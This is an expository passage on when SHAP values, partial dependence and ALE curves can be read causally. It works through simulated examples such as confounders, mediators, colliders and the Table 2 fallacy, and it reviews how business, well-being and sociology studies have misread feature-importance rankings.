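If the other features are mediators, an ALE curve adds up small direct effects. Zhao (2024), in the talk *Causal Perspectives on "Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables…"*, shows this starting with a yes-or-no feature. The ALE difference can then be the average change in prediction when people with the value 0 switch to 1 and keep their other features. This matches the formula for the *natural direct effect*, which for a degree is the change in wages if people got degrees but lived wherever they would have lived without one. The formula is valid if no unmeasured variable confounds the relationships between degree and residence, degree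 and wage, or residence and wage. Randomly assigning degrees would remove confounding from the first two relationships but not the third, because ambitious people may both move to cities and earn more.

For example, Bakirov and colleagues include both age and tenure in their model, and older workers have had more time to build up tenure. The Portuguese ALE curve for age therefore leaves out any rise in pay that comes from staying with the same employer.

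Adding up small steps has an advantage over comparing two distant values, which can make the same effect look direct or indirect depending on which value you start from. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Cumulative Natural Direct and Indirect Effects for Causal Mediation Analysis*, illustrate this with smoking, which may cause heart disease both directly and by raising blood pressure. Suppose the severity of heart disease is smoking times blood pressure, and each unit of smoking adds one unit of blood pressure, which averages zero in non-smokers. Going from 0 to 1 unit of smoking raises average severity by 1. If blood pressure stays at its non-smoking level, average severity doesn't change, so the whole effect seems indirect. Going from 1 back to 0 lowers average severity by 1 even if blood pressure stays at its smoking level, so now the whole effect seems direct.

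Kawakami and Tian avoid this contradiction by measuring the direct effect over tiny steps, with blood pressure set at each step to the level that goes with the current amount of smoking. In this example, the accumulated direct effect is half of the total effect, whether smoking increases or decreases. Its formula is the same as that of an ALE curve if the model equals the conditional mean.

If the other features are confounders, an ALE curve can show the total effect, even where overlap fails. Overlap often fails for air pollution, because everyone in a small area breathes nearly the same air. *Nonparametric Inference on Dose-Response Curves Without the Positivity Condition* (Zhang, Chen and Giessing, 2024) estimates the slope of the outcome among people near each exposure level and adds up the slopes. Its formula is the ALE formula plus the average outcome. It gives the average outcome at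 every exposure level if all the confounders are measured and the average slope at each level is the same for the people who have that exposure as for everyone. The slope condition holds in an additive model, where the confounders raise or lower the outcome but don't change the effect of exposure.

In a test on 2,000 simulated cases, the exposure T closely followed a confounder S, and the outcome was T² + T + 1 + 10S plus noise. The usual estimate, which has the same formula as partial dependence, was very unstable at some exposure levels, while the accumulated slopes stayed close to the truth. The additive outcome made this a favourable test for the method. *Doubly Robust Inference on Causal Derivative Effects for Continuous Treatments* (2025) also relies on an additive structure when overlap fails, but the data can't confirm that structure for combinations of exposure and confounder that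 never occur.

When the effect depends on the confounders, the slopes of an ALE curve are easier to defend as causal effects than its overall shape. In the earlier example, a year of schooling was worth more in skilled occupations, and the ALE curve got steeper although no individual's curve did. If occupation is a confounder, the slope at 16 years is still the average effect of a little more schooling for people who have about 16 years.

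A policy question may need only those slopes. The *average derivative effect* is the average change in the outcome, per unit of the feature, if everyone had slightly more of it. *A sensitivity analysis for the average derivative effect* (2025) explains that estimating it requires only *local overlap*: near each person's value, there must be similar people with slightly higher and slightly lower values. The average slope of an ALE curve, weighted by how many people are at each value, estimates this effect if the model's slopes are accurate and the other features remove confounding. However, a model can predict well and still have inaccurate slopes. The average derivative effect also covers only small changes from people's current values, so the estimated effect of one more month of schooling can't be used to work out what a school-leaver would gain from a whole degree.

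## When can a ranking of features be read as a ranking of causes?

A partial dependence curve shows a feature's total effect only if the model's other features are the right ones to hold fixed. A ranking is causal only if this is true for every feature in it. But the features all share one model and serve as controls for each other, and a feature that removes confounding for one may be a mediator for another.

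Even with only two features, a SHAP ranking can differ from a ranking of causes. Suppose a city childhood makes people more likely to get a degree, and nothing else confounds the data. A degree raises the hourly wage by 6 dollars. A city childhood also raises it by 6 dollars, 2 directly and 4 by making a degree more likely. The two causes have equal effects, but SHAP ranks degree far ahead of city.

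| | Degree | City |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | 6 | 6 |
| Effect in the model | 6 | 2 |
| Mean absolute SHAP value | 3 | 0.75 |
| Mean absolute value if the model contained the total effect | 3 | 2.25 |

Most of the gap exists because the model holds degrees fixed when comparing city residents with other people, which removes 4 of city's 6 dollars. The rest exists because three of the four people live in the city, so city varies less than degree does.

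No single model gets both effects right, because city must be in the model to estimate the effect of a degree, and degree must be left out to estimate the full effect of a city childhood. An analyst could fit two models and report 6 dollars for each effect, but the effects overlap, since 4 of the 6 dollars from a city childhood come through degrees. She therefore can't add them up or show them as shares of a whole, as a SHAP plot does.

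In the story where degrees lead people to move to cities, the total effects are 7 dollars for a degree and 2 dollars for living in a city. The ranking then has the right order, but the plot doesn't show which story is true.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Table 2 of a medical paper often lists an adjusted association for every variable in a single regression. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) warn against reading all these numbers as the same kind of effect.

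Their example is a regression that predicts strokes over ten years from HIV infection, smoking and age. They assume that age affects smoking, that age and smoking both affect the risk of HIV infection, and that all three affect the risk of a stroke. Even if the regression is exactly right, its coefficients mean different things:

- for HIV, the total effect;
- for smoking, only the direct effect that doesn't pass through HIV; and
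- for age, only the direct effect that doesn't pass through smoking or HIV.

Now suppose that something unmeasured, such as stress, affects both smoking and strokes. The coefficient for HIV is still right, because holding smoking fixed blocks the path from stress to HIV. But the coefficient for smoking is now confounded, and the coefficient for age is biased too. Age and stress are unrelated, but both affect smoking, which makes it a collider, so holding it fixed makes them correlated. The model still has to include smoking to get the coefficient for HIV right.

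Stress could also produce a misleading interaction, in which HIV appears to raise the risk of a stroke more among smokers even though giving up smoking would not change the effect of HIV. Different slopes for smokers and non-smokers in a SHAP scatter plot therefore do not by themselves show that smoking changes the effect of HIV.

Westreich and Greenland suggest fitting a separate model for each total effect. If there are no unmeasured confounders, the model for HIV includes all three variables, the model for smoking leaves out HIV, and the model for age contains only age. They also worry that researchers who want a simple table will avoid flexible models, whose coefficients are hard to interpret. A SHAP bar plot removes that obstacle by summarizing a random forest much as Table 2 summarizes a regression, but it has the same problem as the table.

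A control variable can remove all confounding and still have a coefficient with no causal meaning. In *On the Nuisance of Control Variables in Regression Analysis*, Hünermund and Louw (2020) simulated 1,000 cases with a treatment, an outcome and two related background variables, one affecting the treatment and the other affecting the outcome. Controlling for the first is enough to estimate the treatment's effect, and the regression gave 0.97, close to the true value of 1. The control's own coefficient was 0.54, which does not measure a causal effect.

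Hünermund and Louw compare that 0.54 with zero, the control's true direct effect. The control also raises the treatment one for one, so its total effect is 1, and the coefficient matches neither. In a SHAP ranking of this regression, the control would be about 45% as important as the treatment. Hünermund and Louw recommend leaving controls' coefficients out of results tables, which would also mean leaving controls out of a SHAP bar plot.

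### A ranking compared with known effects

Of the eight features in the subscription simulation by Dillon and colleagues, the discount, advertising spend and the number of bugs a customer reported have the highest mean absolute SHAP values. None of the three has the effect on renewal that its SHAP values suggest.

The regional economy is not in the top three, although the model estimates its effect well. In the formula that generates the data, moving from the worst economy to the best adds 0.7 to the log-odds of renewal, while the largest possible discount adds less than 0.2.

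Discounts and bug reports both rank high because they are proxies for customers' unmeasured need for the product. Sales staff offer larger discounts to customers who seem less interested, and those customers leave more often anyway.

Advertising is a proxy for two features that *are* in the data, because the company spends more on advertising to heavy users and to customers who upgraded recently. The model's trees are at most two splits deep, so a split on advertising is an efficient way to capture some of the effects of both usage and upgrades. Penalties for complexity (*regularisation*) encourage this kind of substitution. Double machine learning avoids mistaking these effects for an effect of advertising, and finds no evidence of one in the same data.

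By contrast, the importance of sales calls is too low. Each call adds 0.035 to the log-odds of renewal directly, 0.105 by creating another interaction with the customer, and about 0.126 by increasing the customer's need for the product. "Interactions" is a separate feature in the model, so much of the calls' effect is attributed to it. When Dillon and colleagues fitted a model with sales calls as the only feature, the SHAP values were closer to the true effect. This works because nothing in the simulation affects how many calls a customer gets. A model with only advertising would be badly confounded.

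SHAP's bar plot can help find such problems by grouping features that carry overlapping information about the outcome. In this example, it groups advertising with usage and upgrades, and sales calls with interactions, while the economy is left ungrouped. But discounts and bug reports also look fairly independent of the other measured features, and both are heavily confounded. So the grouping can give a reason to distrust a feature's rank, but it can't show that the rank is causal.

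It also can't show whether two overlapping features are a cause and its mediator or a cause and its confounder. Dillon and colleagues think it is generally safer to control for a feature when in doubt. They argue that leaving out a confounder can create a false effect, whereas including a mediator tends to hide or split up a real one. This advice doesn't account for colliders, since controlling for one can also create a false effect.

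### Breakfast and diabetes

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give an example of a collider in which every step can be calculated. A doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has ignored the instruction to skip breakfast. The reading is

glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0. In the simulation, 15% of patients have diabetes, the average carbohydrate intake is 60, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Breakfast and diabetes are unrelated.

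A good model should nevertheless use the size of the breakfast. If the reading is 130, the probability of diabetes is about 97% for a patient who ate 30 units of carbohydrate, 21% for one who ate 60, and 0.2% for one who ate 90, because a large breakfast is enough to explain a high reading. In a beeswarm plot, the patients who ate the most therefore have negative SHAP values for carbohydrates. A reader who interpreted these values causally would conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

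Glucose is the collider, since both breakfast and diabetes affect it. In the version of Shapley values that Martin and Haufe criticise, carbohydrates (C) contribute nothing if they join before glucose (G). If they join after it, they contribute

E[Y | C, G] − E[Y | G],

where Y is diabetes. Holding glucose fixed creates the misleading association. Martin and Haufe's method, *causal context Shapley* or cc-Shapley, replaces this contribution with

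E[Y | C, do(G)] − E[Y | do(G)].

If someone set the glucose level to 130 artificially, the level would give no information about diabetes, so knowing about the breakfast would not change the estimated risk of diabetes. The contribution of carbohydrates is then zero, and so is their cc-Shapley value.

Knowing the causal diagram doesn't always help if the method still explains the model's output. Martin and Haufe find that the method in *Causal Shapley Values* also gives carbohydrates a misleading negative role here. This happens because it applies causal reasoning to the features but still uses the model's prediction as the payoff.

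In another of their simulations, the patients did skip breakfast, and the features are blood glucose, average blood sugar and body mass index. On its own, a high body mass index goes with a higher probability of diabetes. Its ordinary Shapley values are negative, because its contributions when added after the blood measurements are negative and outweigh the positive contribution it makes alone. With cc-Shapley, a high body mass index again raises the probability.

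Even so, a cc-Shapley ranking is not a ranking of causes. The method intervenes on the other features but only observes the feature it is scoring, so glucose gets a large positive value even though a high reading is a result of diabetes. Martin and Haufe chose this design because a related method, do-Shapley, also intervenes on the scored feature and gives no credit to any feature in the breakfast example. They see that as a drawback, but giving no credit is correct when the goal is to find the causes of diabetes.

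The method also needs a correct causal diagram with no hidden common causes. It requires fitting two models for each combination of a feature and a set of other features, and eight features have 1,024 such combinations.

### Consequences and proxies that outrank causes

A consequence of the outcome, such as glucose in the diabetes example, can rank first because it may predict the outcome better than any cause. If a wage survey recorded income tax, a model could predict wages very accurately from tax alone, and the importance of degree might fall close to zero.

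In *Trying to Outrun Causality in Machine Learning*, Vowels (2022) simulated 10,000 cases with eight features. One feature, X, raises the outcome by 2 for each unit, entirely through a mediator, D. Another feature, H, is half the outcome plus a little noise. In a random forest with all eight features, H was the only one with a notable SHAP importance, even though X has a correlation of 0.92 with the outcome.

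When Vowels then removed H, the forest's SHAP values favoured D and a cause of X. After he also removed D and a consequence of D, a linear regression and a neural network both gave X high importance, but the forest's ranking was still hard to explain. An analyst would need to know the causal diagram to decide which three features to remove.

Even the full list of contributions used to calculate a feature's Shapley value can't separate causes of the outcome from its effects. Ma and Tourani (2020), in *Predictive and Causal Implications of using Shapley Value for Model Interpretation*, study how much each feature improves the prediction when it is added to each subset of the others. They assume that every independence in the data reflects the causal diagram. Under that assumption, a feature improves the best possible prediction in every subset if and only if it is a direct cause or a direct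 effect of the outcome.

Ma and Tourani also give an example in which the top-ranked feature is neither a cause nor an effect of the outcome. Three independent causes affect the outcome equally. A fourth feature, S, depends on the same three causes but has no effect on the outcome. For instance, the causes might be schooling, experience and skill, the outcome wages, and S a bank's credit score based on the same three things. Using Shapley's formula to split the R² of a linear regression among the four features gives 0.165 to each cause and 0.255 to S. Yet adding S to a regression that already includes all three causes does not improve it.

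This calculation refits the regression for every subset of features, so S gets credit whenever a subset omits some of the causes. Conditional SHAP gives credit to proxies for a similar reason. Marginal SHAP would give S zero if the fitted regression were exactly right, because S's coefficient would be zero. But a regularised model may use S in place of the causes, as the subscription model used advertising, and marginal SHAP then gives S credit too. Chance can also determine which of several correlated features the model relies on. *The Attribution Impossibility* reports that rankings were unstable in this way in 68% of 77 public datasets.

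Marginal SHAP has the opposite weakness, because it can miss a cause that works only through other features. In another of Ma and Tourani's examples, one variable affects two others, which affect the outcome. The first variable gets more credit there than the other two combined, but marginal SHAP would give it zero, because an ideal model that includes the two mediators would not depend on it.

### When the order is causal

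Vowels's other simulation shows that a ranking can be right. Eight independent features each raise the outcome by 1, and nothing else affects both a feature and the outcome. The regression coefficients, the random forest's own importance scores, and the SHAP values from the forest and the neural network were each about equal across the eight features.

A SHAP ranking can be read as a ranking of total effects if:

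- no feature affects another, and the outcome affects none of them;
- nothing unmeasured affects both a feature and the outcome;
- the features are independent, so the model has no reason to use one as a proxy for another;
- the model is accurate and has no important interactions; and
- the features vary on comparable scales.

Observational data rarely meet these conditions, but an experiment can. Suppose employers rate invented job applicants, and a researcher decides by separate coin tosses whether each applicant has a degree, lives in a city and has work experience. Because the coin tosses set every feature, no feature can affect another and nothing can confound their effects on the ratings. In an additive model, each feature's mean absolute SHAP value is half the size of its effect on the ratings, so ranking the features by either measure gives the same order.

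The coin tosses also put the features on the same scale, because each feature applies to about half of the applicants. No study design can do this for features such as years of schooling and city residence, because someone has to decide how many years of schooling are comparable to a move to the city. A cause that doesn't vary, such as a minimum wage that covers everyone in a survey, gets no importance.

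Even in an experiment, interactions can make a ranking by mean absolute SHAP value differ from a ranking by average effect. In the earlier model of office and trade jobs, a degree had an average effect of zero but a mean absolute SHAP value of 1.50 dollars.

A ranking of direct effects requires somewhat less, because it allows the features to affect one another. Hünermund and Louw say that the coefficients of controls have a causal meaning only if the regression includes every direct influence on the outcome. This condition is stricter than necessary, since an unmeasured influence doesn't bias the coefficients if it is unrelated to all the features. But an analyst would have to defend that assumption for every feature in the ranking, and a survey may have dozens.

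Some decisions also call for comparing total effects rather than direct ones. In the upbringing story, the model correctly estimates that a degree has three times the direct effect of a city childhood. But a government choosing between scholarships and helping families move to cities would want to compare the total effects, which are equal.

### Rankings as description

Some researchers use rankings only to describe their data, not to find causes. *Table 2 Fallacy in Descriptive Epidemiology* (Dharma, Fu and Chaiton, 2023) argues that machine learning can help them avoid the fallacy of treating every adjusted odds ratio in a regression table as an effect. Readers can easily make this mistake when a table lists dozens of them. Each ratio also holds the other variables in the model constant, whereas these researchers want to describe the world as it is. Importance scores show only which variables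 matter most for prediction, and researchers can use them to choose hypotheses for a proper causal study.

Different models can rank the same predictors differently. One study fitted four kinds of model to a survey of 1,414 LGBTQ+ people aged 16 to 29 in Ontario and Quebec, and ranked about 70 possible predictors of alcohol abuse using importance scores other than SHAP. Cannabis use, cocaine use and suicidality ranked highly in the neural network, while age, internalised homophobia and how open people were about their identity ranked highly in the random forest. Only one variable, adverse childhood experiences, was in the top ten of both. For some variables in the two regression-based models, the confidence intervals extended down to 0 or up to 100%.

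Dharma and colleagues acknowledge these differences. They recommend giving more weight to predictors that several models select, to those that earlier research makes plausible, and to the model that predicts best. They also say they do not advocate over-relying on machine learning for causal inference.

Their argument holds for the table, since a ranking without coefficients offers less to misread. But they also recommend partial dependence plots to show the direction and size of each association. Those plots hold the other features fixed, so they make the same "all else equal" comparison as a regression. The paper also returns to causal wording when it describes the neural network's plot as showing that more adverse childhood experiences "increased the risk" of alcohol abuse. The survey measured cannabis use and suicidality at the same time as drinking, so drinking could have influenced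 them.

A descriptive ranking also needs a clear definition of "associated". In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) distinguish between whether a feature helps to predict the outcome by itself and whether it still helps once all the other features are known. No importance score can measure both, they point out. In the wage example, income tax and last year's salary would each be strongly associated with wages, but either might add little once the other was known.

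Some importance scores don't reliably show which features are related to the outcome in the population, let alone which ones cause it. Ewald and colleagues simulated two nearly identical features that were unrelated to the outcome. A linear model with interactions predicted almost perfectly but gave them coefficients of 0.36 and −0.36, which cancel out in real cases because the two values are nearly equal. Shuffling either feature broke the link between them, so both appeared important. Marginal SHAP breaks the same link and would also credit both. It can therefore describe the model correctly but misrepresent the population.

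To answer the simpler question of which features are associated with the outcome, Ewald and colleagues suggest testing each feature directly, and Vowels recommends measuring each association separately. This avoids the problem of shared controls, but the results are still not causal. In Vowels's simulation, one feature has a correlation of −0.59 with the outcome, although each unit of it *raises* the outcome by 2. The correlation is negative because a common cause raises that feature and lowers another variable, X, which has a larger influence on the outcome.

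In *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research*, Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo (2026) defend exploratory studies of many variables when little is known about a subject, as in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic. They see much less value in another study that finds age and body weight associated with diabetes. They also ask researchers to avoid phrases such as "protective factor". If a paper calls low education a risk factor for poor control of blood sugar, a policymaker may expect more education to improve it, even though money or access to care could explain the association. For the wage model, an analyst can safely write that predicted wages vary more with degrees than with city residence. The claim that degrees matter more than where people grow up would be false in the upbringing story, where the two effects are equal.

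## How have social scientists used these tools, and how often do they read them causally?

Many published papers treat SHAP values as findings about the world rather than about a model. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME, an older method that fits a simple regression to a model's predictions around one case. In 63 of them (42%), the researchers drew conclusions about the data. Another 15% were worded ambiguously.

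### What business researchers concluded

Ragodos and colleagues found more than 700 papers published since 2018 and read through them until they had 150 that used either method to explain a model. Of these, 91% used SHAP. Some researchers took the sign of a SHAP value as the direction of a feature's effect on the outcome. Others ranked features by their importance to the outcome itself, or picked out a few as the most influential. One paper claimed that SHAP revealed what drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly. Another recommended a machine-learning model with SHAP as an "alternative to OLS" (ordinary linear regression).

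Publication in a leading journal made little difference. Journals that Ragodos and colleagues class as top journals published 76% of the 63 papers and 73% of all 150.

The 42% is the share of papers that used the explanations to describe *marginal effects*, meaning how the outcome changes with a feature. Ragodos and colleagues note that such effects are causal only under further assumptions, so the figure does not measure how many papers made causal claims. For example, a paper that used SHAP only to claim that price and sales go together would count. The classification also depends on how the reviewers read each paper's wording, and the 150 papers are not a random sample.

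### Signs and rankings against a known formula

To test whether conclusions like these would be correct, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applicants with ten features and used a linear formula to decide who got a loan. A neural network predicted 86% of the decisions correctly. For 100 applicants, they checked whether each SHAP value had the same sign as the feature's effect in the formula, and whether the SHAP values ranked the features in the right order. On both tests, SHAP did no better than random numbers.

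Much of this failure comes from reading the sign of a SHAP value as the direction of an effect. Even in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value has the opposite sign from its coefficient for anyone below the feature's mean. One simulated applicant had no late payments in two years, compared with an average of 12. Late payments got his largest SHAP value, although credit score has the largest coefficient in the formula. The SHAP values reasonably explain why his prediction is unusual, but they don't show which feature matters most to lenders.

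He is married, and marriage slightly improves an applicant's chances in the formula, but his SHAP value for being married was negative. An exact SHAP value for the true formula would have been positive, so the neural network had probably learned the wrong effect.

Ragodos and colleagues then simulated 100 datasets with between 3 and 100 independent features, a linear rule and no noise. The models classified 82% to 99% of new cases correctly. With more than about 20 features, SHAP values generally had the right sign less than half the time, and LIME's coefficients about half the time. A SHAP value of exactly zero counted as a wrong sign for any feature that matters, so SHAP isn't necessarily worse than guessing. Both methods also ranked the features poorly and often missed the three most important ones.

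Ragodos and colleagues' main remedy is to divide each SHAP value by the person's distance from the feature's mean. In a linear model, such as the original wage formula, this recovers the coefficients exactly. In the loan simulation, it raised the average rank correlation between the SHAP ranking and the true ranking from near 0 to about 0.6, but the signs for being married and having a cosigner were right less often than before.

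Dividing a SHAP value by the feature's distance from its mean is less reliable when features interact. In the model of office and trade jobs, person C's SHAP value for degree is 1.5 dollars. Dividing by 0.5, C's distance from the mean, gives 3 dollars, but the degree adds 6 dollars to C's prediction. Division also magnifies small errors for people close to the mean. If someone has 0.1 years more schooling than average, an error of 10 cents in the SHAP value becomes an error of 1 dollar per year of schooling.

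Other changes helped to varying degrees:

- **More accurate models.** Results improved as predictions did, but some signs were still wrong when the model was almost perfect at ranking approved applicants above rejected ones.
- **Independent features.** Making the credit score independent of the features that had determined it, and having a cosigner independent of marriage, improved the rankings.
- **Simpler models.** A neural network with two hidden nodes predicted almost as well as one with 100, and its SHAP values identified the most important features more reliably.
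- **Averaging ten networks.** This improved LIME's results but made no significant difference to SHAP's.

Ragodos and colleagues also tried their approach on real mortgage applications, treating the coefficients of a published logistic regression as the correct answer. A simpler network with divided SHAP values matched the regression's sign significantly more often for 10 of the 12 features. This is weak support for using SHAP to learn about lending, because nobody knows whether the published regression is right, and if it is, an analyst could fit that regression and skip SHAP. Ragodos and colleagues conclude that these explanations can suggest hypotheses about data but should not be used to confirm them.

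### Causal wording and its readers

Social scientists used causal language for associations long before SHAP existed. *Narrative License*, a University of Pennsylvania project on overstated research findings, examined 194,631 cross-sectional articles from across the social sciences. A cross-sectional study measures everything at one time, so it usually can't establish which variable changed first. On average, 46% of the articles used causal language in the title or abstract, and the share rose sharply between 2000 and 2024.

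This figure is close to the 42% in the business review, but it measures something different. The Pennsylvania researchers counted causal wording in studies that used any method, whereas Ragodos and colleagues looked for any conclusion about the data in papers that used SHAP or LIME. The larger study suggests that machine learning is not the main source of the problem.

In the Pennsylvania experiments, readers were more likely to think a finding was causal if the abstract used causal phrases. The effect was weaker when the abstract clearly labelled the study's design and kept to the language of association. The same project found that summaries by large language models often strengthened causal claims and removed hedges, so people who read only a summary may not see a paper's careful wording.

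People can also read too much into an explanation that is worded correctly. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people several kinds of explanation for a logistic regression or a decision tree. For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it supported and another about something it left unspecified. They understood feature-importance explanations better than most other kinds, but were more likely to draw unsupported conclusions from them. Participants who drew such conclusions were more confident than those who recognised the explanation's limits.

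Xuan and colleagues tested members of the public on simple models, and they did not test specifically for causal misreadings. Their result is still a reason to doubt that a bar plot is safe just because everyone finds it easy to read.

### Three studies of well-being

Well-being researchers have drawn conclusions of very different strength from similar tools. In *What Makes a Satisfying Life?*, Gentile, Bia and colleagues (2025) predicted life satisfaction in the British Cohort Study, which follows people born in 1970. They used Shapley values and a shuffling method to interpret a random forest. With only a few explanatory variables, neither the forest nor regularised linear regression did much better than ordinary regression, but with a richer set, both predicted noticeably better. Marital status and emotional health were the most important predictors, while gender became insignificant in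 the forest.

These results describe who tends to report a satisfying life. They don't show that marriage makes people more satisfied, because satisfied people may be more likely to marry and stay married. Emotional health and life satisfaction may also partly measure the same thing. Gentile and colleagues' result for gender means only that gender adds little to the prediction once the other variables are known. Gender could still have a large total effect. If it affects life satisfaction through emotional health or marriage, a model that includes both will assign it little importance.

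Samartzidis, Quatrosi and von Dulong (2025), in *Gender and Age Matter!*, predicted average life satisfaction in 388 regions of OECD countries. They reduced 134 indicators to 16 predictors and fitted a random forest, which explained 78% of the variance in regions left out of the fitting, compared with 67% for linear regression. They drew ALE curves rather than partial dependence curves to avoid unrealistic combinations of regional characteristics. They wrote "predictors" instead of "determinants" to avoid implying causation.

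The employment rate was the most important predictor. Surprisingly, the number of men per 100 women among people over 65 was about as important as disposable income. Samartzidis and colleagues suggest that where there are fewer older men, more older women live alone, have small pensions and need care from younger women. They present this as a hypothesis for causal studies to test.

The study is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but this hypothesis has many plausible alternatives. Older men are scarce where men die early, and poverty or poor health care could cause both early deaths and low life satisfaction. The data are regional averages, so they can't show whether the older women who live alone are the people who are dissatisfied. Because the test regions were a random quarter of the total, the training data included other regions from the same country for most of them. The forest's accuracy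 may therefore come partly from variables, including the sex ratio, that indicate which country a region is in.

The evidence for an interaction between employment and the elderly sex ratio also has a problem. Samartzidis and colleagues report that predicted satisfaction is higher where both are below average or both are above it, and they explain this by the time people have to care for older relatives. But the horizontal axis of the plot is labelled "Subjective perceived corruption", as is that of the plot they use to check the result with another algorithm. This may be only a labelling error, but as published, the plots don't clearly support the explanation.

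Samartzidis and colleagues recommend policies that would make health, incomes, working time and pensions more equal between women and men. They call these implications tentative and say that causal studies must verify them. A high importance score for the sex ratio is not a good reason to adopt such policies, though there may be other good reasons.

*Enhancing Happiness and Life Satisfaction in University Students* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) moves more directly from ranking predictors to giving advice. Long and colleagues fitted models to answers from 816 Chinese students in a 2022 survey and tested them on 724 students from the 2020 survey. Interpersonal relationships had the highest SHAP importance for happiness, and confidence about the future had the highest for life satisfaction. Long and colleagues acknowledge that cross-sectional data limit causal inference, but a page later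 they describe the results as evidence-based guidance for universities and recommend building students' confidence and social connections.

The survey can't support that advice on its own. Students rated their relationships, confidence and happiness in the same survey, so a happy student may have given higher ratings throughout. Depression could also lower all three. Even if good relationships make students happier, the SHAP ranking doesn't show how much a university programme could improve those relationships, or whether the money would be better spent elsewhere.

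The happiness model is also too unreliable to screen for students who need support. It detected only 36% of the unhappy students in the 2020 data. Its overall accuracy was 83%, slightly below the 84% that Long and colleagues would have got by predicting that every student was happy. The model did rank happy students above unhappy ones more often than chance, so the answers contain some information about happiness.

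Long and colleagues treat the similar SHAP importances in the two surveys as a sign of robustness. But they calculated both from the same fitted model, and the calculation doesn't use the students' actual happiness. The similarity shows that the model's inputs varied in much the same way in 2020 and 2022. To check whether the ranking is robust, they would need to fit a new model to the 2020 data.

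### Finding what a regression misses

Flexible models are more useful to social scientists as a check on a regression whose variables they have already chosen for good reasons. Verhagen (2024), in *Incorporating Machine Learning into Sociological Model-Building*, sets out how to do this:

1. Fit the planned regression, and fit several flexible models to exactly the same variables.
2. Compare how well they predict cases left out of the fitting.
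3. If a flexible model predicts clearly better, use its SHAP values to look for missing curves and interactions, then add these to the regression.

Keeping the same variables matters because a search for better predictions could otherwise add mediators and colliders. The researcher still decides what to control for, and the algorithm only helps find the shape of the relationships.

A regression that assumes the wrong shape for one variable's effect can reverse the estimated effect of another. Verhagen simulated 900 older people whose concern about climate change rises with age, most steeply between 65 and 75. Having grandchildren also raises concern in the simulation, but people with grandchildren tend to be older, so the estimated effect of grandchildren depends on how the regression models age.

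| Treatment of age | Estimated difference for people with grandchildren | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| straight line | −0.02 | 1.42 |
| line plus age squared | −0.68 | 1.39 |
| separate slopes for age ranges (correct) | +0.57 | 1.22 |

The second regression fit better than the first, and its estimate was statistically significant but had the wrong sign. A boosted-tree model had a typical error of 1.24, from which a researcher would recognize that both of the first two regressions were missing something. The scatter plot of its SHAP values for age showed the changes in slope that the regression had to include.

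Sociologists rarely check whether their regressions have the right form. In the 2022 issues of two leading sociology journals, Verhagen found 32 articles that relied on controlling for measured variables, and none reported a standard test for this.

He also simulated wages for 50,000 people, with returns to schooling and experience that differed between men and women. The best of four conventional regressions explained 44% of the variance. It included sex as a control, which moved the whole wage curve up or down but did not let its slope differ between men and women. A boosted-tree model explained 89%, and its SHAP values showed that the curves differed by sex.

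In Verhagen's study of nearly 630,000 London house sales, a boosted-tree model explained over 30 percentage points more of the variance than the usual regression once the data included travel time to the nearest local centre. The SHAP values for travel time were very scattered, and Verhagen concluded that the model had used neighbourhood measures such as travel time to identify individual neighbourhoods. The improvement is therefore not evidence that travel time itself has a powerful and complicated effect on prices. A simpler regression that gave each neighbourhood its own price level explained 84% of the variance. The results showed that the usual neighbourhood measures leave out a great deal, which could bias estimates of what an extra room or a larger floor area is worth.

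The gains can also be modest. For Americans' identification with the Democratic or Republican party, a flexible model explained 11.9% of the variance, compared with 6.1% for a standard regression. Its SHAP values suggested that higher income goes with Republican identification more strongly among White respondents than among others. Verhagen acknowledges that there is no rule for how large a gap in fit should worry a researcher. A closer fit also can't make up for an unmeasured confounder. A researcher who finds an interaction in a SHAP plot should test it on data that she didn't use to find it, because an ordinary significance test on the same data doesn't account for the search.

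### Models tuned for prediction

Del Giudice (2024), in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy*, warns against treating a model tuned for prediction as an explanation without considering what the tuning has changed. The warning applies to descriptions of associations as well as causal claims. Regularisation, for example, shrinks effects or removes variables because a slightly wrong model often predicts new cases better than a more realistic one that follows the noise in a small sample. A variable can also rank high because it was easier to measure accurately. If a survey records schooling exactly but skill only through a rough test, a model may rely more on schooling even if skill matters just as much.

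His examples come from neuroscience. One study trained a model to tell men's brains from women's, reached 97% accuracy, and presented the few regions the model used as the main differences between the sexes. But the method assumed that only a few regions would matter, so finding a few is poor evidence that the others are alike in men and women.

Del Giudice also describes the opposite mistake. Another study trained five models that classified brains with 86% to 90% accuracy but relied on different regions. The researchers took this disagreement as evidence against the existence of typical male and female brains. That conclusion could be correct, but the disagreement is only a reason to distrust the models' rankings of regions, since equally accurate models often rely on different variables when many of the variables overlap.

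The student survey has a related weakness. Long and colleagues used lasso regression to choose predictors of life satisfaction and happiness, then compared the two lists. Lasso kept general health only for life satisfaction. Health may still be related to happiness, though. Lasso may have dropped it because depressive symptoms, which stayed in the model, carry much of the same information.

Verhagen's procedure largely avoids the problem because researchers use the flexible model only to find possible changes to an ordinary regression, which produces the final estimates and which readers can inspect. Del Giudice describes a similar practice in brain research, where one team fitted both a predictive model and a standard linear model and compared them. Some brain regions mattered only in the predictive model, and he suggests following these up because the linear model may have missed an interaction.

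Business researchers have also used SHAP rankings as a starting point. Ragodos and colleagues cite a study that used SHAP to find features associated with restaurants' survival, then estimated their effects with causal forests, a method designed for causal questions.

### What papers should report

Better reporting would help, but a methods checklist is not enough. Long and colleagues followed STROBE, the standard checklist for observational studies, and disclosed their design, missing data and causal limits. They still gave universities advice that the design couldn't support. The Pennsylvania experiments suggest that it would help to state the design in the abstract, where more readers will see it, and to use the language of association there too.

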